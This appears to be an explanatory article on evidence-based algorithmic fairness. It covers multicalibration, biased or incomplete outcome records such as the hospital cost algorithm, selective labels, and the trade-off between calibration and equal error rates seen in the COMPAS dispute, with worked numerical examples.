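# Evidence-based algorithmic fairness: making predictions about people follow recorded outcomes

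## What it means for a predictor to follow outcome data

Evidence-based algorithmic fairness is an approach to judging programs that score people, for instance on how likely they are to repay a loan, fall ill or graduate on time. It requires the scores to agree with recorded outcomes, both on average and within every group that can be identified with the available data and computing power. The approach grew out of theoretical computer science. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced its central requirement, multicalibration. Under this requirement, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should have the positive outcome, in each of many overlapping groups at once.

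### Scores, outcomes and errors

A bank deciding on loan applications might have features for each applicant, such as income, years in the job and past debts. For each past borrower it also has an outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A predictor is a rule that turns a person's features into a score between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability that the person will repay. The bank fits the predictor to data on past borrowers and then uses it on new applicants, who have no outcome yet.

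Suppose 100 people apply and the bank lends to all of them. The predictor gives 60 of them a score of 0.8 and the other 40 a score of 0.3. Of the 60, 48 repay, as do 12 of the 40. In total 60 of the 100 repay, so the base rate, meaning the share of a group whose outcome is 1, is 60%. The predictor is also calibrated, which means that among people with a given score v, a share of about v have outcome 1. Here 48 of 60 is 0.8 and 12 of 40 is 0.3.

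False positives and false negatives arise only once somebody makes a decision. The false positive rate is the share of people with outcome 0 whom the decision rule flags. Here, flagging an applicant means approving the loan. If the bank had approved only the applicants with a score of 0.8, it would have lent to 12 of the 40 people who fail to repay, a false positive rate of 30%. The false negative rate is the share of people with outcome 1 whom the rule does not flag. The bank would have turned away 12 of the 60 people who repay, a false negative rate of 20%. A different cutoff can change both rates while the scores stay the same.

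Calibration on its own is a weak requirement. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor which always gives the average is perfectly calibrated. The bank could give all 100 applicants a score of 0.6 and be calibrated without learning anything about any of them. Two calibrated predictors can also disagree about the same case. One forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days.

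### The probability nobody observes

A borrower takes out a particular loan once and either repays it or doesn't, so the outcome doesn't reveal the borrower's true probability of repaying. This makes it hard to define the right score for an applicant as that probability, which the literature writes as $p^*(x)$, the chance of outcome 1 for a person given the information $x$ about them.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to interpret a bank's prediction that an applicant has a 0.7 probability of repaying. If the bank knows only a few coarse facts, applicants fall into a small number of types, and 0.7 can mean that 70% of people of that type repay. This interpretation fails once the bank has each applicant's transactions and browsing history, because every applicant is then the only one of their type. The second interpretation supposes that each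 person has their own probability of repaying and that the outcome is a draw from it. That may be true, but outcomes alone cannot reveal those probabilities, or even whether they are all 0 or 1.

Researchers in evidence-based fairness therefore assume $p^*$ exists, because this makes definitions easy to state, but they check predictors only against outcomes. Richer data does not remove the problem. A genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely, as Dwork and colleagues remark, but it does not determine whether a person can repay a loan.

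### Two ways for unfairness to get in

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a predictor might discriminate. The training data may already favour some people over others, or the analysis may introduce a bias that the data do not support. Their paper deals with the second. In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, *Multicalibration*, they point out that such discrimination can arise even from ground truth data.

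Their example is a mortgage lender and a poor community whose members, on average, are unlikely to repay. An algorithm that maximises the lender's returns might distinguish only between applicants from elsewhere, where there is more money to make, and give everyone in the community the same low score. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the community has 1,000 members, of whom 300 would repay. Of these, 180 belong to a subgroup of 200 people with steady work, and the other 120 are among the remaining 800. The lender gives all 1,000 a score of 0.3 and lends to nobody below 0.5.

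The scores pass a check for calibration within the community, because everyone there has a score of 0.3 and 30% of them repay. But the 200 people with steady work repay 90% of the time, and the lender refuses them all, even though its files contain the information that sets them apart. Reingold calls this "algorithmic stereotyping" in a set of lecture slides, *Algorithmic Fairness & Loss Minimization*. The harm can also perpetuate itself, since a community that gets no loans stays underrepresented among borrowers. Multicalibration rules out giving everyone in the community the same score, provided that the 200 are one of the groups for which the scores must be calibrated.

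Following outcome data does not correct bias already in the data. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, describe a talented woman who is less likely to succeed at a news organisation that is hostile to women than at one that supports them. The hostile organisation's personnel records may be entirely accurate, but a predictor that follows them will give her a low score, and calibration within groups will not raise it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name unfair data as the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address. The same limit applies to any criterion that uses only features, predictions and outcomes.

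Both problems occur in actual lending. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, found that widely used credit scores predict default less well for minority and low-income people. AUC, a measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't, was 7–9% lower for these groups. More advanced machine-learning models showed the same pattern, and the study traced the gap mainly to the credit reports, not to the scoring algorithms. It estimated that the difference in noise accounts for roughly half of the disparities in access to credit. A lender can't remove that difference by training a better model on the same reports, because they lack the necessary information.

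*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits a financial technology company and finds a fault in its risk model, which left out race and gender and made predictions that were miscalibrated across groups. Adding race and gender is one way to correct this statistically, though US fair lending law forbids it. In the audit's illustrative calculation, the correction would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black borrowers. So making predictions match recorded outcomes more closely does not always help the group that a fairness rule is meant to protect. Whether the correction would be fair depends a good deal on how far one trusts the recorded defaults, which multicalibration takes as given.

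### As far as the data and the computer allow

Dwork and colleagues state in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that a predictor should, above all, reflect the available evidence, typically past outcomes, as closely as statistical and computational resources allow.

If the scores had to be right for every possible group, the bank would need perfect foresight. One such group consists of exactly the applicants who will go on to repay. Their outcomes are all 1, so their scores would all have to be 1 as well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an auditor who, once the outcomes are in, finds a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. The auditor must decide whether the learning algorithm missed a pattern it could have learned or these people were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' answer is to require the scores to be right for every group that somebody could have identified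 efficiently from the data beforehand, and for no others.

An extreme case shows the effect of the two limits. Half of all applicants are certain to repay and the rest are certain not to, so every true probability is 1 or 0. *Learning from Outcomes*, a 2019 paper by Dwork, Kim and colleagues on ranking people, describes two situations in which the bank still cannot tell the two groups apart.

In one case, chance alone decided who belongs to which half. If the bank has outcomes for 10,000 of a million applicants, those outcomes carry no information about the other 990,000, and a faster computer would not help. In the other case, a rule links the features to the halves, but no efficient procedure can find it or do noticeably better than guessing, even with more data of the same sort. Cryptographers work with functions of this kind, whose output looks random to anyone with realistic computing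 power.

In either situation a score of 1/2 for everyone is the best the bank can defend. If the features tell it nothing usable about an applicant, then a score of $s$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 1/2$. Nor can the record of outcomes refute that score. Compare a second world in which every applicant really does have a 50% chance. There the score of 1/2 is exactly right and the whole error of 1/4 comes from chance. In the world of hidden halves nothing is left to chance, and the whole 1/4 comes from the distance between the score and the truth. The bank sees an error of 1/4 both times, an instance of what Gopalan and Hu say about squared error generally: its size doesn't show how much of it was avoidable. In the 2023 paper Dwork and colleagues go further and adopt it as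 an axiom that no computation on a finite sample can settle whether uncertainty exists at all.

An applicant from the reliable half might object, with some justification, that they were certain to repay but got a score of 50%. However, nobody with the bank's data and computers could have known that they would repay. The mortgage lender also gave a whole population one score, but a feasible check of its files would have picked out the 200 people with steady work.

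The strength of this reply depends on the data, though. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a lender that knows nothing about its applicants except whether they belong to the poor community. The lender can then do no better than give every member the same score, which meets the requirement but protects nobody inside the community. If the lender collected bank statements and they separated the reliable half from the other, a score of 1/2 for everyone would no longer be defensible, because it would not agree with the evidence.

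### How the idea got its name

Parts of the idea are older than the fairness debate. In the early 1980s the statistician Philip Dawid proposed that forecasts should at least be calibrated. Later forecasting researchers required calibration on many sets of days at once, such as odd-numbered days or days that follow forty days of rain.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum extended this to groups of people in their 2017 multicalibration paper (published in 2018). Dwork and colleagues introduced the term "evidence-based" in their 2019 ranking paper, where they treat the 0/1 outcomes in the training set as the "evidence" and ask that a ranking be consistent with them. They also note that all but one of their results still hold if each person's actual outcome replaces $p^*$.

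Michael Kim's Stanford thesis, *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness* (2020), joined the two lines of work. It shows that multicalibration for scores is equivalent to a fairness condition for rankings, and describes both as encoding one notion of "evidence-based fairness". The paper on outcome indistinguishability (preprint 2020, published 2021) then used the name for a whole framework. Under its restated requirement, no test in a given class should be able to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the scores.

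*On learning, fairness, and complexity*, an Oxford thesis, uses the name "multigroup fairness framework" for this approach. That name can also cover criteria that the true probabilities may fail, such as equal treatment or equal error rates across many groups. Dwork and colleagues use "evidence-based" only for work built around tests that the true probabilities always pass.

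## Checking whether the recorded outcomes are fit to follow

Because multicalibration takes the recorded outcomes as given, anyone building a predictor should examine them before training. Most of the checks need information from outside the dataset.

| Check before training | Failure it catches | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome measure what the decision is about? | A poor stand-in, such as health costs for health need | A second measure, such as diagnoses or laboratory results |
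| Do the records capture the outcome equally well in each group? | Events missing more often for some people | A close review of a random sample of cases |
| Are there outcomes for people whom past decisions turned away? | A record that covers only the people selected | Some decisions made at random |
| Do the features carry as much information about each group? | Able people who look like everyone else in the data | New features |
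| Would people have had the same outcomes under fair conditions? | An accurate record of past injustice | A stated view of what fair conditions would be |

### Health costs in place of health

The best-known case of a poor stand-in comes from American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that picks patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. The team obtained the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above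 the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and its scores were well calibrated for cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 that year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients, however, were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The gap arises because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands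 of work and childcare, and distrust of doctors.

Multicalibration against cost would not have fixed this. Even a predictor that matched costs exactly in every possible group would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. Adding Black patients to the collection of groups would have changed little, because Black patients' costs were only 3–4% higher than those of White patients with the same score at the two points discussed above.

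Changing the outcome made a large difference. The team trained three new predictors in the same way on the hospital's data, again without race, and looked at the patients each placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome used in training | Black share of top-scoring patients | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
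| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first predictor and the last. The study's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

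The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had reduced the disparity much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same numbers at random from each score band.

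Health need is a stand-in too, since the hospital wants to find the patients whom the programme would help most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this kind of reason, accurate predictors often fail the people they are meant to serve. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects on students, while a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University found a 7-point rise in graduation rates. Past help can also distort the record, because a patient whom a programme kept healthy will look like someone who never needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large distortion of this sort.

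### Events the record misses

Even when the record tracks the right outcome, it may be more complete for one group than for another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true disease rate of 0.30, so 300 people in each fall ill. Doctors record 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. The record then contains 270 cases from the first group and 180 from the second, and a predictor that follows it gives average scores of 0.27 and 0.18. A clinic that screens everyone with a score above 0.2 would screen the first group and skip the second, although the disease is equally common in both.

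No test on the record can reveal the error. If $s(x)$ is the chance that doctors record a case in a person with features $x$, and they never record a case that did not occur, the recorded rate is

$$r(x) = s(x)\,p^*(x),$$

and the data determine only the product. A world with true rates of 0.27 and 0.18 and perfect recording would produce the same dataset. A richer group collection doesn't help, because every group's scores would be compared with the same incomplete record.

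Requiring calibration within each group can even move scores further from the truth. A predictor that ignored the two groups would give everyone about 0.225, but requiring calibration lowers the second group's score to 0.18. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a related pattern in experiments on standard datasets. Underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness when the group's labels were sound. But with even fairly weak label bias, it could be better for the group to leave it out of the training data altogether. The damage was greatest in datasets where other features were strong proxies for group membership, presumably because a model can then learn the group's biased labels without having group membership as an input.

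Re-examining people whom the record counts as healthy would reveal the problem. In the example, 30 of the 730 such people in the first group are ill, as are 120 of the 820 in the second. If doctors re-examined a random 100 from each, they would expect to find about 4 missed cases in the first group and 15 in the second.

Software can't replace this outside knowledge. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit for clinical risk models that tries to separate faults in the model from noise in the labels, using columns that the auditor chooses as proxies. In one stress test, the researchers planted a fault in the model and supplied unrelated columns. The audit missed the fault in all 48 runs, returning a clean result in 36 and attributing the disparity to label noise in 12.

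### Checking calibration without complete outcomes

A builder who knows how the record became incomplete can correct some of the resulting errors. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) gives methods for estimating and correcting multicalibration from "weak" labels, meaning data that do not pair each person with a reliable outcome. In its main setting, a hospital has a random sample of confirmed cases and a second sample, drawn from the whole population, with no recorded outcomes.

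To check calibration in one group and one band of scores, the hospital has to compare the number of cases there with the sum of the scores. The scores need no outcomes. For the cases, it can multiply the total number in the population by the share of confirmed cases that fall in that group and band. Write $c$ for an indicator of the group, $w$ for an indicator of the score band, $f$ for the score and $Y$ for the true outcome. Then

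$$\mathbb{E}[c\,w\,(Y-f)] = \pi_+\,\mathbb{E}_+[c\,w] - \mathbb{E}[c\,w\,f],$$

where $\pi_+$ is the base rate and $\mathbb{E}_+$ is an average over people with outcome 1. The left side is the calibration error, and the right side contains nothing that the hospital cannot estimate.

This assumes that the hospital knows the base rate and that the confirmed cases are a random draw from all cases. Uneven recording violates the second assumption. In the example above, there are 600 true cases among 2,000 people, and the second group accounts for 180 of the 450 recorded cases, or 40%. The formula would assign that group 40% of the 600 true cases, so the estimated rates would be 0.36 and 0.24, when both should be 0.30. Knowing the overall base rate corrects the total but not the split between the groups. To correct the split, the hospital would need the base rate or the recording rate for each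 group.

Futami and Ishida treat two further settings in detail. One uses two unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of cases. The other uses only people with outcome 1 and requires each person's true probability of that outcome, which is hard to obtain in practice. The correction procedure is the same throughout. It finds a group and score band with a large estimated error, shifts those scores slightly, and repeats until no large error remains.

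They tried this with six kinds of predictor on four tabular datasets, and with larger models on images and text. In the first two settings, the estimates were mostly close to those computed from complete outcomes. In the third, some were further off, probably because the supplied probabilities came from a fitted model. Predictors trained on weak labels were less well calibrated before correction, so correction could improve them more. Weak labels could also improve predictors trained on complete labels. Platt scaling, a simple two-parameter adjustment of all the scores, often did as well as the group-by-group procedure or better.

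These results are encouraging for a builder who knows how the outcomes were recorded. But Futami and Ishida made their weak labels from complete data using known rules, so their experiments provide little evidence about records whose gaps nobody has studied. They list the need for reliable base rates and mixing proportions as a main limitation.

### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is the outcome of interest and $Z$ is 1 if $Y^*$ is observed and 0 otherwise. Unlike the hospital, the bank at least knows which outcomes are missing.

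Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files and 500 of them would repay. Loan officers meet them all, form impressions that never enter the file, and lend to 400, of whom 300 repay. A predictor trained on the borrowers gives this file a score of 0.75, which is right for past borrowers but much too high for new applicants, half of whom would repay. If the bank instead counted every refused applicant as failing to repay, the score would be 0.30. Without further assumptions, the data are compatible with any repayment rate from 30% (if none of the 600 refused applicants would have repaid) to 90% (if all of them would have).

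Whether a predictor fitted to the people selected in the past also works for everyone else depends on how those people were selected. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal diagrams to work through the cases in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If selection depended only on features and group membership that the predictor also uses, the best predictor for the selected people is also the best predictor for everyone. If selection also depended on the outcome, as it does in effect when officers notice signs of reliability that aren't in the file, the predictor can be calibrated on the selected people and miscalibrated on the rest. Nobody can detect this from the selected people's data without knowing something about how they were selected.

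Measures of fairness have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compute a disparity only among accepted people, and considers using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. In the lending example, a model that had learned only from borrowers would fill them in at 0.75 and repeat the error. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them would default. The missing outcomes in lending are also hypothetical, because a refused applicant never had a loan to repay, whereas a refused patient either has the disease or doesn't.

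### Students whose ability the features cannot show

Sometimes the outcomes are sound but the features are inadequate. In their 2019 ranking paper, Dwork and colleagues describe a wealthy school that offers advanced courses and a poor one that does not. Students at the second school may be just as capable of advanced work, but their records cannot show it.

As an invented example, suppose each school has 100 applicants to a university, 50 of whom would graduate on time. At the wealthy school, 50 applicants took advanced courses. Of these, 45 would graduate on time, as would 5 of the other 50, so the predictor gives the two groups scores of 0.9 and 0.1. At the other school, all the files look alike, so everyone gets 0.5. The scores are calibrated in each school and in every group that the files can define. If the university admits applicants with scores above 0.6, it takes 50 students from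 the wealthy school and none from the other.

The mortgage lender that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe had files that could be used to tell its applicants apart. The university has no such files for these students. Because $p^*$ is relative to the information available, 0.5 counts as their true probability.

Records of another 10,000 students from the same school would only make the university more certain of the 0.5 score. A new feature, such as a placement test that both schools offer, could change the scores. If it separated the students as well as advanced courses do, half of them would rise to 0.9 and the rest would fall to 0.1. Better features help the able students and hurt their classmates.

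A recorded feature can also mean different things for different people. *Differential Expressiveness*, an undergraduate thesis (Shen, 2024), gives the example of Advanced Placement exams, which American students pay to sit. A wealthy student may register for an exam in every advanced course they take, while a poorer student with the same courses and equally good results pays for only one or two. If the data include family income, calibration within income groups can correct for what two exams mean on average in each group, but it can't distinguish a poor student who took six advanced courses from one who took two if both sat two exams.

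Dwork and colleagues suggest a way to tell when the evidence about a group is too thin. They compare different rankings that all agree with the average outcomes in the group collection, and count how many of the group's members each ranking places in the top tenth. If everyone at the poorer school gets a score of 0.5, none of them are in the top tenth. If a random half of them get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, the averages of large groups chosen in advance stay about right, but students from the school fill the top tenth. A range this wide means the data do not establish how well qualified these students are, though Dwork and colleagues caution that it may not always be possible to measure the range efficiently.

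### Accurate records of an unfair world

A record can pass all these checks and still describe an injustice, as the personnel files of the hostile news organisation did. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus consider a borrower with a disability in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a 2020 comment in *Nature* that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Employers who discriminate are less likely to hire this person, which makes the loan harder to repay. Equalized odds requires error rates to be the same in each group, but it does not remove the problem because errors are still measured against the same recorded defaults.

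Dwork and colleagues (2023) ask what a builder can do about this with only real-world outcomes. They object to forecasting researchers saying that "Nature" assigns people their probabilities, since family wealth, racism and sexism shape them too. In their model, somebody specifies a transformation $\tau$ that takes a person's features and true probability and returns the probability that the person would have in a better world, $q^* = \tau(p^*)$. Nobody has outcomes from that world, so they study when an algorithm can learn a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to $q^*$ without them.

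Dwork and colleagues base their answer on a thought experiment. They replace each person's true probability with the result of a coin flip weighted by that probability, so that everyone ends up at exactly 0 or 1. The recorded outcomes would look the same as before, as with the loan applicants secretly divided into halves. The transformation must therefore give the same result, on average, whether it starts from the probabilities or from the coin flips. They call this robustness to random instantiations and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

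If every member of a group has a true probability of 0.5, and the better world adds 0.2 to each probability, up to a maximum of 1, then everyone moves to 0.7. Applied after the coin flips, the same transformation moves half the group from 0 to 0.2 and leaves the other half at 1, for an average of 0.6. The transformation therefore fails the test, and no algorithm can learn even the group's average in that better world, because the same data are consistent with both averages.

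A proportional correction passes. Suppose group A has an average probability of 0.6 and group B, the group above, has 0.5, and in the better world the averages would be equal. Leave A unchanged and move each member of B from $p$ to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p$, with

$$\alpha = \frac{0.6-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.2.$$

Now 0.5 becomes 0.6. After the coin flips, 0 becomes 0.2 and 1 stays at 1, so the average is again 0.6. For a fixed rule that acts on each person separately, the test comes down to whether the new probability is a straight-line function of the old one, and the cap at 1 prevents that.

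The proof also gives a method for training the predictor. In group B, the method keeps every outcome of 1 and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability 0.2. It then runs an ordinary multicalibration algorithm on the altered data. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

The theorem shows which better worlds are learnable but not which one is right, and many people would dispute the choice of equal averages between groups. A transformation also cannot supply missing information. Dwork and colleagues consider a group whose members all score 0.5 because the features don't distinguish them. If a correction assigns each member 0 or 1 at random, each person's average over the random choices is still 0.5. A university that wants to find the able students at the poorer school still has to collect better features.

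### What gaps between groups can show

People often look for such problems by comparing a predictor's performance across groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that this comparison can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. In the school example, suppose the university predicts graduation for everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Its predictions are correct for 90% of the students from the wealthy school and 50% of those from the other, although no predictor could do better with those files. Accuracy can therefore differ between groups even when the data are representative and the model is the best possible. The best predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well in every group in any of the settings that the paper analyses.

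The absence of a gap also proves little. If the outcome is biased, a predictor can predict the wrong thing equally well for everyone, as the hospital's cost predictor did.

For a more controlled comparison, Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the whole population so that its mix of features matches that of one group, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the gap disappears, the difference in features accounts for it. In US census data, features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

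When the same features imply the same chance of the outcome in each group, a very bad predictor that ignores group membership passes this comparison as easily as the best one. Neither the simple comparison nor the controlled one is reliable under selection bias unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

Kusner and Loftus object more generally that different causal processes can produce the same data. They imagine records of visa applicants that list country of origin, religion, type of work and the decision. Officials might hold an applicant's religion against them, or religion might be associated with refusals only because both depend on country of origin. Without extra assumptions, the two processes can generate identical records, and then no criterion computed from features, scores and outcomes, including multicalibration, can distinguish them.

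A builder can claim that a multicalibrated predictor agrees with the recorded outcomes in the groups tested, but that agreement is no evidence that the record is free of discrimination. Causal methods have the same problem, because they too need knowledge from outside the data. Kusner and Loftus suggest experiments, such as sending doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with ethnicity. They add that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination, and that a bad causal model can make discrimination worse. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital's algorithm without a complete causal model, because the medical records contained a second measure of health that they could compare with cost.

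## Choosing between calibrated scores and equal error rates

A builder who trusts the recorded outcomes still has to choose a fairness criterion. Two options are calibration within groups, which compares people who received the same score, and equalized odds, which compares people who had the same outcome. Both seem reasonable, and a perfect predictor would satisfy both, but they conflict when prediction is imperfect and the groups have different base rates.

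### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of these cases in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Among defendants with no recorded reoffence within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of White defendants had scores above 4, which ProPublica counted as high risk.

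Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of high-risk Black and White defendants went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. Chouldechova's analysis confirmed both these replies and ProPublica's complaint. All the findings can be true together because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants (51%) than among White defendants (39%).

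### A worked example

Suppose a predictor gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have each score. In group B, 200 people have a score of 0.8 and 800 have a score of 0.2. The decision rule flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 have outcome 1 | 200, of whom 160 have outcome 1 |
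| People with a score of 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 have outcome 1 | 800, of whom 160 have outcome 1 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flagged people with outcome 1 | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 680, or 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

The rule treats two people with the same score identically, regardless of group. Yet people with outcome 0 are more than three times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A, and people with outcome 1 are much more likely to be missed if they are in group B. If a flag means detention, group A has reason to complain, because its innocent members are detained more often. Group B has reason to complain if a flag means a loan, since its reliable borrowers are refused more often.

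### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova explains the pattern with an identity. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have outcome 1. The rule correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people with outcome 0 gives

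$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The false positive rate is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ for group A and $0.47 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.059$ for group B. If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the rule never flags anyone wrongly.

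In the COMPAS data, if predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. Chouldechova also considers lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level while holding the predictive value at 59%, the figure for White defendants. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then rise to around 70%.

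Equal predictive value is not quite the same as calibration. Two groups can have calibrated scores and different predictive values if the flagged members of one mostly score 0.9 and those of the other mostly score 0.6. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore work with the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They assume that people with the same features have the same chance of outcome 1 in either group, which costs no generality because the features can include group membership. The scoring rule may know all of these chances exactly and may use randomness. They then ask when three conditions can hold together:

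- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with outcome 0 have the same average score in both groups.
- People with outcome 1 have the same average score in both groups.

It has been proved that calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that everyone's chance is 0 or 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of people with outcome 0, and $y$ the average score of people with outcome 1. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with outcome 1. In a group of $N$ people, $\mu$ of whom have outcome 1, this gives

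$$(N-\mu)\,x + \mu\,y = \mu.$$

In the worked example, the equation for group A is $500x + 500y = 500$ and the equation for group B is $680x + 320y = 320$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. The actual values are $x = 0.32$ and $y = 0.68$ in group A, and about $x = 0.24$ and $y = 0.50$ in group B. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line, and many pairs of averages would satisfy both.

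The argument applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to a computer's, because it doesn't depend on how the data arose or who produced the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Compromise is still possible when the violations are moderate. Chouldechova finds that letting the predictive values for Black and White defendants differ by a few percentage points allows a wide range of error rates, and suggests that this may sometimes be the best course.

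### What equal error rates cost

A builder who wants equal error rates can get them by changing the decision rule. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds, describes how to do this with an existing score. For each group, the builder works out every pair of false positive and false negative rates that a cutoff, or a random choice between two cutoffs, can produce. A rule with equal error rates must use the same pair for every group, so the builder chooses the pair with the lowest expected loss from those available in all groups.

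In group A, flagging a random share of the people who score 0.8 gives a true positive rate of four times the false positive rate. In group B, flagging everyone at 0.8 and some of the people at 0.2 gives points on the line

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{15 + 17\,\text{FPR}}{32}.$$

The two lines cross at a false positive rate of 5/37 and a true positive rate of 20/37. Moving away from that point in either direction adds errors. The rule reaches it by flagging 25/37 of the high scorers in A, all the high scorers in B, and 3/37 of the low scorers in B.

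| | A, cutoff at 0.5 | B, cutoff at 0.5 | A, equal rates | B, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 | 338 | 265 |
| Share of them with outcome 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Total errors | 200 | 200 | 297 | 239 |

Errors rise from 400 to about 536 among the 2,000 people. The rule does not flag 162 members of A with a score of 0.8 and flags 65 members of B with a score of 0.2, choosing both sets by lottery. If a flag is a loan, about 13 more reliable borrowers in B receive one, while 130 reliable borrowers in A lose theirs. If a flag means detention, the number of people detained who would not have reoffended rises from 140 to 159.

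Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, for cases where outcome 1 is something like repaying a loan. People who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in each group, but the false positive rates may differ. In the example, flagging all the high scorers in B and five-eighths of those in A achieves this with the fewest errors, about 513.

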